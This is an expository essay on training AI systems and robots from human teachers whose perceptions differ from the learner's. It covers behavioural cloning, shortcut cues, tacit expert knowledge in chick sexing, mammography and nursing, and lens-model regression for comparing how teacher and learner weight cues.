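# Teaching AI systems that perceive different things from their human teachers

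## The teacher, the learner and what each perceives

Much AI training depends on human teachers. A person may perform a task while a machine records it, correct the machine's attempt, sort examples into categories, or score finished work. A learning algorithm then adjusts the system until its behaviour fits what the person did or approved. Robot arms learn this way, and chatbots largely do too. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues find human judgements at every stage of the training that aims to make AI systems behave as people prefer, from choosing the data to auditing the result. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) says that oversight of AI currently "bottoms out in human judgement".

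A human teacher bases her judgments on what she perceives. The AI system learning from those judgments has its own inputs, such as cameras, sensors or text, which may omit something she noticed or include something she never saw. Even when both receive the same information, they may rely on different parts of it. The system can therefore copy a competent teacher closely and still learn the wrong lesson.

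A worker in a packing house presses each mango with her thumb, then drops it in one of two bins, one for mangoes ready to sell today and one for those that need more time. A robot with a camera over the belt learns from her choices, and some versions also have a pressure sensor in the gripper. Scientists commonly sort by feel too. In *The Association Between the Flesh Colour and Carotenoid Profile of 25 Cultivars*, researchers judged full ripeness mainly by the firmness of the pulp, which they measured by hand. According to Liao, Du and colleagues (2025) in *Quantitative Hardness Assessment with Vision-based Tactile Sensing for Fruit Classification and Grasping*, people typically judge firmness by pressing until they reach a certain force and then noticing how far the surface has given way.

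### Observations and teaching signals

The true situation, s, is the mango's firmness, colour, sugar and bruises, whether or not anybody notices them. The teacher receives an observation o_T = f_T(s) and the learner an observation o_L = f_L(s), where each f maps the situation to what that party perceives. For the worker, o_T is the feel, look and smell of the fruit, while for a robot with only a camera, o_L is an array of pixels. *RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) uses nearly the same notation for simulated agents whose teacher is itself a program with privileged information. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction for a household robot, where the home is the state and the sensor readings and camera images are the observation.

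The teacher's signal is what she gives the learner for training. A demonstration is a performance for the learner to imitate, as when the worker sorts a crate while the robot records. A correction replaces something the learner did with something better, as when she moves a hard mango out of the "ready" bin. A label names the category of an example, such as "ready" or "not ready" for a photograph of fruit. A rating scores the learner's work, say seven out of ten for a tray. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) defines demonstrations, corrections and ratings similarly and adds the comparison, in which the teacher picks the better of two performances. Developers often prefer comparisons because they assume that people find them easier than scores.

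All these signals depend on the situation only through o_T. If two mangoes seem identical to the worker, the robot cannot learn from her actions or words how they differ.

The signals are meant to teach an intended concept, which is the distinction the teacher wants the learner to draw in both new and familiar situations. Here the concept is "soft enough to sell today", and it applies to any mango on the belt. A cue is a feature that a judgment or action depends on, and the worker's cue is firmness. If the robot relies on yellow peel because yellow peel predicted her choices during training, it has learned a shortcut.

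The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is behavioural cloning, which trains a model to predict the teacher's action from the learner's observation. In robotics, as Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, explain, an operator steers the robot by remote control while the system stores the camera images, the robot's own state and the operator's commands. The data are then pairs (o_L, a), where a is the action the teacher chose. Training adjusts a policy π_L(a | o_L), a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, until the recorded actions come out as probable as possible. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the best policy on this measure is

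π_L(a | o_L) = P(a | o_L),

the share of occasions on which the teacher took action a when things looked like o_L to the learner. The teacher chose on the basis of o_T, but o_T appears nowhere in the formula, and neither does her reason.

### Where the two perceptions differ

The worker sorts mangoes by firmness, which the robot cannot detect without a pressure sensor. Two mangoes of the same greenish gold, one hard and one soft, are different situations s₁ and s₂ that give the camera the same picture, so f_L(s₁) = f_L(s₂). She puts them in different bins, but the robot has to treat them alike, however well it has learned. Suppose she finds 70 of every 100 such mangoes ready. A perfectly trained clone gives "ready" a probability of 0.7 for each of them, and if it always takes the likelier answer, it gets the other 30 wrong. More demonstrations make the 0.7 estimate more exact but don't remove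 these errors. Researchers call the remaining shortfall the imitation gap. Builders of harvesting robots face the same problem. Near-ripe and ripe blackberries are so close in colour that the gripper in *Tendon-Driven Soft Robotic Gripper with Integrated Ripeness Sensing for Blackberry Harvesting* (2023) has its own ripeness sensor.

*Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026) isolates the effect with a task in which a robot has to pick up a block with the nearer hand, but the block starts outside its view. In one set of demonstrations, the operator stood in the room, saw the block and reached for it directly. The robot trained on these recordings chose the correct hand in 50% of 30 trials, no better than chance. Restricting the operator to the robot's own view hardly helped (53%), because the operator already knew where the block was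 and still reached without looking. In the last set of demonstrations, the operator made the robot lean over and look before choosing a hand, and the trained robot's accuracy rose to 100%. The 53% result means that o_T has to include what the teacher remembers or has heard, as well as what she can see at the moment.

The robot may also perceive something that the worker does not, as apples show more clearly than mangoes. *Deep spectral–spatial learning for robust bruise detection and internal damage estimation* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the first day after a knock, an apple's flesh often browns under a peel that looks untouched. The researchers dropped steel balls on 87 Fuji apples and imaged them over 18 days with a camera that also detects near-infrared light, which people cannot see. Their best model located the bruises with an F1 score of 0.98 on apples it had not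 trained on, where 1 would mean no misses and no false alarms. Ordinary sight would not have been enough to teach the model to find the fresh bruises, at least. The annotators drew their boxes on pictures computed from the infrared bands, so they also relied on what the camera detected beyond human sight.

A worker who sorts apples by sight and touch cannot detect a hidden bruise, so she puts the bruised apple among the good ones. A robot that clones her choices learns to do the same, even if its infrared camera shows the bruise. Better sensors do not by themselves improve what the robot learns, and they give it more ways to go wrong. Suppose one orchard sends riper fruit, in trays with a mark that only the infrared camera picks up. The mark will predict the worker's choices without having caused any of them. Researchers call a learner's reliance on such a mark causal confusion.

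If the robot is given a pressure sensor, both it and the worker can feel the fruit's firmness and see its colour. Touch can reveal ripeness: when Liao and colleagues had a gripper with a touch sensor squeeze mangoes and kiwis over several days, the force rose more slowly and peaked lower as the fruit ripened. But although the worker's choices depend on firmness, behavioural cloning doesn't require the robot's choices to depend on it too. If ripe fruit in the training crates is mostly yellow, the robot can predict the worker's choices from colour nearly as well as from firmness.

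Robots that learn from several senses tend to rely on one. Shikada and colleagues trained a two-armed robot on tasks such as closing a zipper and folding a towel, using camera images, a language instruction and motor currents, which reflect contact. When they randomly blanked out all the images for one in ten of the short bursts of motion that the policy plans, successes fell from 14 in 30 trials to 2. They trained another version while intermittently blanking out whichever input dominated, and it succeeded in 15 of 30 trials with or without the interruptions. Five trials per task is a small sample. The operators presumably watched what they were doing too, so relying on vision was hardly a mistake in itself, but ordinary training had made the robot heavily dependent on it without anyone intending that.

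Adding a sense can make a robot worse at some tasks. In *Self-Supervised Anchoring of Fingertip Sensing to Proprioception and Proactive Actions* (2026), touch and proximity sensors in the fingertips raised success at picking up a cup from 11.7% to 61.7%, but lowered success at opening a lid from 43.3% to 28.3%. This may be partly because many robot models are built on networks trained on images and text from the internet. Such networks contain little information about touch, according to *Tactile-Based Robotic Manipulation* (2026).

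### What good agreement leaves open

The robot's score often doesn't show whether it has learned the shortcut. Imagine 1,000 training mangoes, of which 960 are either soft and yellow or hard and green, and 40 are mismatched. The rule "yellow means ready" agrees with the worker on 96% of them. The worker herself uses the rule "soft means ready", but if the robot reads softness from a sensor that misjudges one fruit in twenty, that rule agrees with her on only 95%. An algorithm that selects rules only by their agreement with her will therefore choose the colour rule.

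If no fruit is mismatched and the sensor is perfect, the two rules give the same answer on every example, so any training objective that depends only on the answers scores them equally. Which rule the robot learns then depends on details the worker has no part in, such as the design of the network or what it learned beforehand. The usual safeguard in machine learning is to test on held-back examples. This catches a model that has memorised its training crates, but it can't distinguish these two rules, because colour and firmness go together in the held-back crates as well.

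*A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) notes in a review of earlier work that high predictive performance does not by itself show that a model relies on the intended features. D'Amour and colleagues showed in 2022 that a single training procedure can produce many models that score alike on familiar data but behave differently when conditions change. Research reviewed in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) therefore recommends using stress tests, rather than scores on held-back data, to decide which model to trust.

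In *Developing an Automatic Color Determination Procedure for the Quality Assessment of Mangos*, peel colour tracked ripeness in the varieties Nam Dokmai and Mahachanok, but the method worked poorly for Kent, whose peel does not change colour gradually as the fruit matures. A robot that learned to judge ripeness by colour from Mahachanok mangoes could match the worker almost perfectly for a season and then fail on the first truckload of Kent, while she could still judge ripeness by pressing the fruit with her thumb.

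Agreement is still worth measuring. A robot that matches the worker on 60% of the fruit has clearly missed something, and a high score rules out any cue that would have predicted her choices badly. But the score can't distinguish between cues that rise and fall together. A packing house that handles only Mahachanok might be content with the colour rule, but the difference between those cues matters when the fruit changes.

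### Why the teacher may be unable to explain

One remedy is to ask the worker what she goes by and build that into the robot. This might work for firmness, since most people who judge fruit by squeezing it know that they do so. Much skilled judgment is harder to explain. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that "There are things that we know but cannot tell", which he later rephrased as "we can know more than we can tell". A cyclist keeps his balance without knowing how, and may hold an entirely mistaken theory of how he does it. People recognise a face at a glance, but any description they give of it would fit millions of others. Chick sexers, who sort newly hatched chicks into males and females, are a favourite example from working life.

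People can also give a wrong answer when asked what they respond to. Polanyi cites experiments in which psychologists flashed nonsense syllables at people and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects learned to anticipate the shock at the right syllables, but named the wrong ones when questioned. Similarly, a sorter who sincerely says "I go by softness" might be responding in part to the smell at the stem, and a robot built to her description would lack a cue she relies on.

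Showing the learner examples instead does not solve the problem either. Polanyi argues that definitions of external things ultimately depend on pointing at instances, and that the pupil has to work out what the pointing means. When the worker holds up a soft yellow mango and says "like this", a new colleague can use her own sense of touch and years of eating fruit to guess what "this" refers to, while the robot has to rely on whatever its sensors and earlier training provide. Weber and Taneja (2026) want software to learn a professional's method by observation, but they concede in *The Digital Apprentice* that many models will fit any finite set of observations.

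Polanyi did not think such knowledge must stay hidden. Motion studies can identify some muscular acts in a skill that the performer could not have listed, and people readily notice the shock syllables once someone has identified them. The worker may be able to learn to name a cue she fails to mention, or an experimenter may be able to find it by varying the fruit and watching how her choices change.

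## Cues that skilled observers use but do not report

Hatcheries that supply egg farms want to separate female chicks from males within hours of hatching, because males eat feed but never lay. The comb that distinguishes a male takes about a month to appear, and only in the late 1920s did Japanese specialists find a usable difference in newborn chicks. The sexer squeezes the chick's vent open and spends about half a second looking at a pinhead-sized bump that sexers call the bead. Professionals sort close to a thousand chicks an hour this way, and many say they often have no idea how they decide.

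### The man who had sexed 55 million chicks

Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, tried to find out what chick sexers were seeing. Irving Biederman, a vision psychologist, had puzzled on and off for almost twenty years over a textbook figure of chicks' vents and still couldn't tell the sexes apart. Nearly every colleague the pair asked had also failed. Then they read a newspaper article about Heimer Carlson of Petaluma, California, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years. They watched him sort several hundred more and asked him to circle the part that mattered in each picture of a vent.

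Once the researchers knew where to look, they could see the difference themselves. A male's bead is convex, and a female's is flat or concave. Some sexers already described males as "round" and females as "pointy". When the researchers showed Carlson sketches of the shapes, he agreed that they distinguished the sexes. The cue is convenient because a bulge is recognizable from almost any angle, unlike length, which appears to change as the viewer moves.

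An expert may approve a sketch that is wrong, so the researchers tested the cue on people who knew nothing about chicks. They asked 36 students and faculty members to sort 18 pictures, nine of each sex, by intuition, and didn't tell them how they had done. Half the group then spent about a minute reading a page of instructions. It explained how to find the bead, and described a male's as looking like a ball or a watermelon and a female's as either flat or like an upside-down pine tree. Everyone then sorted the pictures again in a new order. Five professionals, with an average of 24 years in the job, also sorted them.

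| | Correct on the 18 pictures | Correct when common types of chick count for more |
|---|---|---|
| Novices before instruction | 60.5% | 65.3% |
| Novices after instruction | 84% | 89.8% |
| Professional sexers | 72% | 84.1% |

Practice doesn't explain the gain. The novices who had no instruction did slightly worse the second time, with 54.1% after 59.0%.

The mistakes are better evidence than the scores of which rule the novices learned. Biederman and Shiffrar calculated the share of each group that got each picture right, then correlated these shares between groups. Before instruction, the correlation between novices and professionals was .21, so a picture that one group often misjudged was only slightly more likely to be misjudged by the other. After instruction it was .82. Two random halves of the professionals correlated at only .57, though with five professionals in total, each half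 is bound to be noisy. Novices could have reached high accuracy with a different rule, but they would then probably have misjudged different pictures. All five professionals misjudged one picture of a female whose bead was lined up with the camera so that it seemed to bulge, a mistake we would expect from people who go by the bulge. Researchers now compare people with AI models in a similar way.

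The study has several weaknesses. The instructed novices were all at Santa Cruz and the uninstructed ones at Buffalo, so the instructions were not randomly assigned. The uninstructed group should have had 18 members, but the results cover 16. The study also had only five professionals, although that is hard to avoid with a rare skill. Shen, Mack and Palmeri (2014), in *Studying real-world perceptual expertise*, recommend studying birdwatching partly because millions of people do it.

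The pictures also put the professionals at a disadvantage. The man who made them in the 1940s wanted to illustrate rare and difficult types. The same five people reported best accuracies in the hatchery that averaged 99.4%, and the figure is credible because their pay depended on accuracy. One hatchery paid them a cent for each correct bird and charged 35 cents for each mistake. In the hatchery they also held the live chick. A sexer can make the bead swell and shrink by pressing harder and softer, which probably makes its shape easier to read. The professional's observation o_T therefore includes the bead's response to her thumbs, which a photograph doesn't show.

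A minute's reading did not produce chick sexers, either. The professionals took between six weeks and three and a half months to reach 95% accuracy on live birds, and years to learn the rare types. One counted 45 types of each sex, and another had heard of more than a thousand. They said that they looked for the bead but also that they matched birds to types. Biederman and Shiffrar suspect that they do both, using the contour for common cases and their memory of particular types for birds whose contour is unclear. If so, nobody could write down a single cue for chick sexing, because the feature that matters depends on the bird.

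A chick sexer who was unsure about a bird showed it to colleagues, and if they disagreed, somebody cut it open and looked at its sex organs. This check doesn't depend on any teacher's judgment. The researchers needed known answers to discover their main result, that the instructed novices beat the professionals by 12 points. If they had marked the novices against the professionals' answers, every picture that a novice got right and the professionals got wrong would have counted as the novice's error.

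Some chick sexers also called doubtful birds male to hide any mistake. A model trained on their sorting would learn that habit along with the skill.

### A hunch with no location

Carlson could at least circle the place that mattered, but radiologists who read mammograms (breast cancer screening X-rays) sometimes can't. In the interview *How Can Radiologists Detect Cancer In a Fraction of a Second?*, the psychologist Karla Evans recalls radiologists and pathologists joking about having "the force" and telling her that they knew at first glance when an image had something bad about it.

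Evans, Haygood and colleagues (2016), in *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*, ran four experiments with 49 specialists to test the hunch that radiologists can recognise abnormal mammograms at a glance. They started with mammograms from 120 women, half of whom had subtle abnormalities, and left out bright specks and obvious tumours that anyone might spot quickly. In the basic version, a pair of images appeared for half a second. The radiologist then marked the most likely location of an abnormality on an outline of the breasts and rated the case on a scale from clearly abnormal to clearly normal.

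The measure of success was d′ (d-prime), the distance between a person's responses to abnormal and to normal cases, in units of their spread. Guessing gives a d′ of 0. The radiologists reached about 1, which is equivalent to roughly 69% correct for someone who favors neither answer. *Radiologists Detect Breast Cancer in 'Blink of an Eye'* (2016), an article in BWH Bulletin, a newsletter of the hospital where one of the researchers worked, reports that they identified about 75% of the abnormal mammograms. At a d′ of 1, that hit rate implies that they also judged more than a third of the normal mammograms to be abnormal. In earlier work by the same group, people without medical training performed at chance, so the ability is learned.

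But the radiologists couldn't locate the abnormality. In the first experiment, 21% of their clicks landed on the abnormal region, compared with 18% expected by chance.

The researchers then tried to find the cue by elimination. Cancer can make a woman's two breasts look different, so they removed that cue by pairing images from different women. Performance dropped but stayed above chance, and radiologists who saw only one breast also performed above chance. Dense tissue is a known risk factor, but other radiologists' density ratings were almost unrelated to the hunches. Removing the fine detail from the images cut d′ from 1.06 to 0.26, while removing the coarse structure made no reliable difference. Surprisingly, radiologists did better than chance even with the healthy breast of a woman who had cancer in the other one. A tumour-free patch covering about an eighth of a breast still gave a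 d′ of 0.33 to 0.40. In 2019, Evans and two colleagues reported a similar signal in mammograms taken three years before any localised sign of cancer was visible.

After four experiments, the best available description of the cue was some property of fine texture, spread through the tissue of both breasts. Nobody could turn that into a one-page instruction. Radiologists also may not depend on this cue when they have minutes, rather than half a second, to read an image, and Evans and colleagues warn against diagnosing anyone from a glimpse. The finding still matters for the choice of teaching signal, because a radiologist who trains a model by drawing boxes around tumours conveys nothing about the cue elsewhere in that breast or in the other one, even if it influenced her.

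### What better questions bring out

Other experts seem unable to explain their judgments until someone asks in a different way. In 1993 Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter published a paper on a technique for "eliciting concrete assessment indicators" from the intuition of nurses in neonatal intensive care. In this technique, called the critical decision method, the interviewer asks about one real incident rather than general rules, draws up a timeline with the nurse, and goes through it point by point to find out what she noticed and suspected.

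Militello (1995) used this method in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* to study necrotizing enterocolitis, an infection that kills part of a newborn's bowel and is fatal in 20% to 40% of cases. Its early signs are easy to mistake for those of an immature gut. She interviewed 14 nurses whom their managers had named as experts and five with less experience, for up to two hours each. They described babies they had rightly or wrongly suspected of having the disease, and babies whose early signs they had missed.

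The textbooks already listed most of the individual signs, such as a swelling belly or blood in the stool, but not their order or combinations. An experienced nurse who saw one or two early gut signs watched more closely. If she also saw signs of infection, such as a change of colour or more pauses in breathing, she usually told a doctor. A hard or discoloured abdomen meant immediate danger. A developer who gave a model the textbook list would have supplied nearly all the right features, but not the order and combinations that make them useful.

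One item on the list from the interviews is "look of the baby", which probably stands for several cues that no nurse separated. The nurses knew how each case had ended, and Militello did not test whether the pattern predicts the disease in other infants. She was surprised to find few differences between the experts and the less experienced nurses. She suggests that two years on the ward may be enough to learn the strategies, but the interview may also have missed the real difference, or the managers may have chosen the nurses poorly. Shen and colleagues advise researchers to measure expertise by performance rather than reputation.

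A later study of newborns, *Sepsis Huddles in the Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* (Coggins, Carr and colleagues, 2024), reviewed cases in which staff had met to discuss a possible infection. The signs that clinicians had recorded as their reason for testing did not predict which infants were infected, but the clinicians' sense of how ill the infant was did have an association with infection. They may have been responding to something they never wrote down. However, there are more ordinary explanations. Every infant in the study had already worried somebody, which makes any single sign look less informative than it would across the whole ward, and clinicians can base a judgment of severity on measurements in the chart.

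Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, measured how much surgeons leave out when they teach. They filmed three surgeons, all with a reputation as outstanding teachers, teaching colonoscopy, the examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. They told the surgeons to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. Afterwards they interviewed each surgeon in detail while reviewing the film, and compiled a checklist of steps and decisions from the answers. While teaching, the three surgeons had explained how to do 50%, 30% and 26% of the steps, respectively, and had mentioned 43%, 25% and 38% of the decisions.

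*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports that three experts left out 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions when they taught cricothyrotomy, an emergency opening of the airway through the neck. In an interview, they described 44% of the full list of actions and decisions unprompted and 66% when prompted.

Sullivan and colleagues attribute the omissions to automation. They argue that with practice a skill runs without attention, until experts have "literally lost access" to their own steps. Their results don't quite support this, because the checklist came from interviews with the same surgeons, so at least one of them could state each item when asked well. For the same reason, the method can't count knowledge that no interview brings out.

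Surgeons probably also use cues that they do not report. One decision on the colonoscopy checklist is how hard the surgeon can push without causing harm. An interview can establish that she makes this decision, but a trainee or a robot would still have to learn what too much resistance feels like.

The knowledge that interviews do recover is useful. Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011), in *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, randomly assigned 26 trainees to learn cricothyrotomy from either a standard lesson or one based on interviews with six surgeons. The trainees with the interview-based lesson scored 17.75 out of 19 when tested on a model of a neck, and the others scored 15.14. The groups had different instructors, and one of the six surgeons taught the interview-based lesson, so the material may not explain the whole difference.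 The groups did not differ reliably on a written test.

Good questions are expensive. Sullivan and colleagues put the cost of analysing one procedure at about 30 hours.

### Unstated or unstatable?

In *The art of chicken sexing*, the philosopher Richard Horsey (2002) thinks that chick sexers are less mysterious than they seem. He quotes one who said "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel", and points out that hardly anyone can say how they recognise a chair or a tiger either. Birdwatchers recognise a distant bird by its overall look, which they call its "jizz", though they can't list the features that make it up. One group gathered to watch a wader whose jizz none of them recognised. When it came close, it turned out to be a very common species that had lost its tail, so the tail had evidently been part of what they went by.

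Horsey argues that experts use separate cues that introspection can't reach, even when they feel that they take in the whole at once. His main evidence comes from reading. Fluent readers feel that they recognise words whole, but when people in experiments had to say whether a word named a flower, they often accepted "rows", presumably because they had turned the letters into the sound of "rose" without noticing. On Horsey's account, the mind picks up such cues automatically, but only from things it attends to. People naturally attend to what distinguishes faces and animals, but not to a bead the size of a pinhead, so a trainer has to point it out before the learner can pick up the cues through repetition.

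This fits the chick study well, since Carlson's circles and a page of instructions did that kind of pointing. It fits the mammograms less well, because letters are separate items that an experimenter can swap one at a time, while the radiologists' signal seems to be spread through the tissue. The signal may still break down into features that somebody will one day name, but Horsey's argument by analogy doesn't guarantee it.

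Polanyi held that people know more than they can tell, although he allowed that experiments can bring some of this knowledge out. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins separates three kinds of tacit knowledge. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could state but don't, because they keep it secret, take it for granted or fail to see that the listener needs it. Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the body, like a cyclist's sense of balance. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and a person acquires it by living there. For example, cycling through a city's traffic takes a feel for how its drivers and riders give way to one another, and Collins thinks nobody knows how to put that fully into rules.

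In these terms, the contour of the bead was relational knowledge. The sexers had already half-described it, and none of them recalled seeing a simple diagram of it during training. Handling the bird is somatic knowledge. So much of the knowledge in this favourite example of what people cannot tell was knowledge that nobody had written down properly. That supports Horsey, but chick sexing is an unusually easy case, with two categories, one small place to look and a right answer inside every bird. Judging a mango "soft enough to sell today" relies partly on collective knowledge, because it depends on what the customers of a particular shop will accept, which nobody can find out by cutting the mango open.

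### Why the expert leaves the cue out

For someone training a robot on the mango sorter's judgment, why she hasn't mentioned a cue matters more than whether the cue is tacit in some deep sense.

The mango sorter may not report a cue because nobody has asked her about it well. This was true of the surgeons, at least for the steps they described once prompted. General questions get general answers, so the interviewer should pick up a particular mango she rejected yesterday and ask what she noticed, what she expected and what would have changed her mind.

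A skilled observer may have no word for the cue she uses. She can instead point to it, choose between two drawings, or hold up two pieces of fruit that differ in the relevant way. Carlson, for example, circled the bead and left the psychologists to describe it. Once somebody has supplied a word, the problem largely disappears, but she may agree too readily with a description that only sounds right. In the chick study, the psychologists guarded against this by giving the description to novices and checking whether they then classified the birds correctly and whether their mistakes matched the professionals'.

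Or she may be unable to notice the cue at all, even though it affects her choices. The readers who took "rows" for a flower were in this position, and the radiologists may be too. Interviewing her further won't help, and may do harm if she gives a confident wrong answer.

An experimenter can tell these explanations apart. Suppose the sorter responds to the smell at the stem but says only that she goes by softness. If she mentions smell as soon as she discusses a particular fruit, the first question failed to elicit it. If she can't describe the smell but reliably picks out the fruit that has it, she lacks a word for it. If she can't pick out that fruit, yet sends more fruit to the "ready" bin whenever the experimenter adds the smell, she is using a cue that she doesn't notice. An experimenter can find such a cue only by studying her behaviour, through experiments like this one, regression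 on her past decisions or, for visual cues, records of her gaze.

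## Measuring an expert's cues without asking the expert

Since the 1950s, psychologists have worked out what experts go by from the judgments they make. To try this on the mango sorter, an experimenter could measure the firmness, colour, size and bruising of 200 mangoes and ask her to rate each one's readiness from 0 to 100. A regression then finds the weights that best reproduce her ratings:

Y_T = b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + b_kX_k + e_T

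Y_T is her rating, each X is a measured cue, each b is the weight on that cue, and e_T is the part of the rating the cues don't account for. A large weight on firmness and almost none on size would suggest that she relies on firmness, regardless of how she describes her judgment.

The approach grew out of psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model. People judge things they can't perceive directly, such as tomorrow's weather or a stranger's intelligence, from cues that indicate them more or less reliably. The cues act as a lens between the person and the thing judged. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025), in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, trace the idea to Brunswik's colleague Fritz Heider and describe an early application by Kenneth Hammond in 1955. Ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four scores on the Rorschach inkblot test. Their estimates typically correlated 0.47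 with the patients' results on a standard IQ test, and regression showed how heavily each psychologist relied on each inkblot score.

A short list of cues can account for much of what an expert does. In *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability*, a study of Irish general practitioners and back pain, the cues explained on average 78% of the variation in a doctor's ratings of case severity and 71% in ratings of the patient's risk of future disability. Present pain and mobility mattered more for severity, and the patient's motivation mattered more for future risk. Because the weights can change with the question, an experimenter who asks the sorter how ripe a mango is may get the wrong weights for "soft enough to sell today".

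### Two judges and one list of cues

The same mathematics can compare a teacher with a learner. Suppose a robot trained on the sorter's choices rates the same 200 mangoes, and the experimenter runs a second regression on its ratings. The lens model equation, which Dhami and Olsson (2008), in *Evolution of the interpersonal conflict paradigm*, give in a form for two judges, splits the correlation between their ratings into two parts:

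agreement = G·R_T·R_L + C·√(1 − R_T²)·√(1 − R_L²)

R_T is the correlation between the sorter's ratings and the ratings her regression predicts, so it measures how well the listed cues account for her ratings. R_L is the same quantity for the robot. G is the correlation between the two sets of predictions, and it equals 1 if the sorter and the robot weight the cues the same way. C is the correlation between the residuals of the two regressions, e_T and e_L.

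The equation holds because the leftovers from a least-squares regression, the part of the ratings it doesn't predict, don't correlate with any cue in it. If both sets of ratings have a variance of 1, the sorter's predicted ratings have variance R_T² and her leftovers have variance 1 − R_T². Her predicted ratings don't correlate with the robot's leftovers, and neither do the robot's predicted ratings with hers. The agreement can therefore come only from the correlation between the two sets of predicted ratings, which is the term with G, or between the two sets of leftovers, which is the term with C.

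Here are two robots that agree with the sorter equally well, with R_T = R_L = 0.8 in both cases:

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| G (match between predictions) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| C (match between leftovers) | 0 | 0.71 |
| Agreement through the listed cues | 0.9 × 0.64 = 0.58 | 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.32 |
| Agreement through everything else | 0 | 0.71 × 0.36 = 0.26 |
| Total agreement | 0.58 | 0.58 |

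Robot A weighs firmness, colour, size and bruising much as the sorter does. Robot B weighs them quite differently, and nearly half of its agreement with her comes from something outside the listed cues or from a nonlinear use of them. Perhaps she and Robot B both respond to wrinkling around the stem, which nobody measured. Or both may count a mango as ready whenever its firmness is below some threshold. Dhami and Olsson warn that this ambiguity makes C hard to interpret. A high value is best taken as a reason to look for another cue.

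A C of zero doesn't mean that the list of cues is complete, either. If the sorter uses smell and the robot can't detect it, smell ends up in her leftovers but not in the robot's. The experimenter can check for missing cues by including some mangoes twice. Suppose her first and second ratings correlate at 0.9, and the listed cues explain 64% of the variation in her ratings. About 90% of the variation is then consistent between occasions, so about 26% comes from something she uses consistently that the regression missed. She mustn't recognise the repeated mangoes, though, and handling can change the fruit between ratings.

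*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) pooled 78 papers that compared people's judgments with the true answers, using the truth in place of the second judge. C averaged 0.03 when researchers gave people the values of the cues, and 0.13 when people had to read the cues from the situation themselves, often after finding them first. A person holding a real mango is in the second situation. Karelaia and Hogarth take the difference to mean that people were using information the researchers had left out. Part of it may instead arise because many experimental papers reported no C and the analysis counted those as zero.

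Correlated cues cause another problem. If soft mangoes also smell stronger, a regression that omits smell will attribute the effect of both cues to softness. Even when every cue is included, the experimenter needs many cases to separate the correlated ones. *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information*, a study of nurses, points out that people who judge too many cases get bored and may start judging differently. An experimenter working with fruit can include soft green mangoes and hard yellow ones, so that colour and firmness are less correlated.

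### Stated weights and fitted weights

Researchers have often asked experts how heavily they weigh each cue, then compared the answers with weights estimated by regression from the experts' judgments. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021), in *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory*, describe one such comparison from a dispute over whether Bowling Green State University paid men and women fairly. In the 1970s, 42 faculty members assigned salaries to profiles that listed 28 facts about a colleague but not the colleague's sex. Forty of them also stated how much each fact counted. For all 40, the regression weights predicted the salaries they assigned to profiles not used to fit the regression better than their stated weights did.

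The comparison behind this lopsided result favored regression. Regression uses whatever weights predict best, so a fact that merely accompanies the judge's real reason can receive weight. A judge who honestly reports her reasons doesn't have that advantage. It is also hard to divide importance among 28 facts on a form, even for someone who knows her own reasons.

Researchers had six negotiators from a bitter 1971 strike at Dow Chemical later re-enact the talks and rate 25 possible contracts. The negotiators had only four issues to weigh, including the wage increase and the length of the contract, but the weights they said they gave these issues didn't match their ratings very closely. They also misunderstood the opposing negotiators, whom they had known for years and were confident they understood.

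People are better at recognising their own policy than at describing it. In a 1989 experiment that Doherty and colleagues also describe, 40 accounting students rated 160 imaginary job offers, each with 19 attributes. Eleven students came back later and were shown the fitted weights of all 40, without names. Seven picked out their own. Each had a one in 40 chance of guessing correctly, so luck is an unlikely explanation, although the students who agreed to return may have been unusually interested in the study. Doherty and colleagues compare this to knowing your own face, which you could pick out of a set of pictures but would describe badly.

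Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) give the strongest recent defence of self-knowledge in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. They object that early studies assumed everyone weighs all of an option's attributes and adds them up. In their studies, only 40% of people chose that way, and the rest took shortcuts such as going by a single attribute. Participants chose between two homes to rent, or two films, 100 times, with nine attributes for each option, and then reported how much weight they had put on each attribute. The researchers fitted each person's choices with a model that allowed for the shortcuts.

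Reported and fitted weights had average correlations of 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. About half of the people choosing homes had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but without them the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. Other people who saw all of a participant's choices, and earned money for accuracy, judged the weights less accurately than the participant did. So participants were probably not just inferring their weights from their own choices.

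These findings are consistent with the radiologists' inability to locate what had alarmed them. The researchers had already separated and named nine attributes of the homes, but a mango comes with no such list. The participants were also members of the public choosing what they liked, so their answers didn't draw on years of practice. People seem to know quite well how much a cue matters to them once someone has pointed it out. A trainer who has fitted weights for several mango sorters could use this by asking each sorter to pick out her own set. If she can't, the list of cues probably lacks something.

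### Hiding part of the scene

Regression can weigh only the cues that somebody thought to measure. In occlusion, an experimenter instead hides part of the scene and sees whether the expert's judgments get worse.

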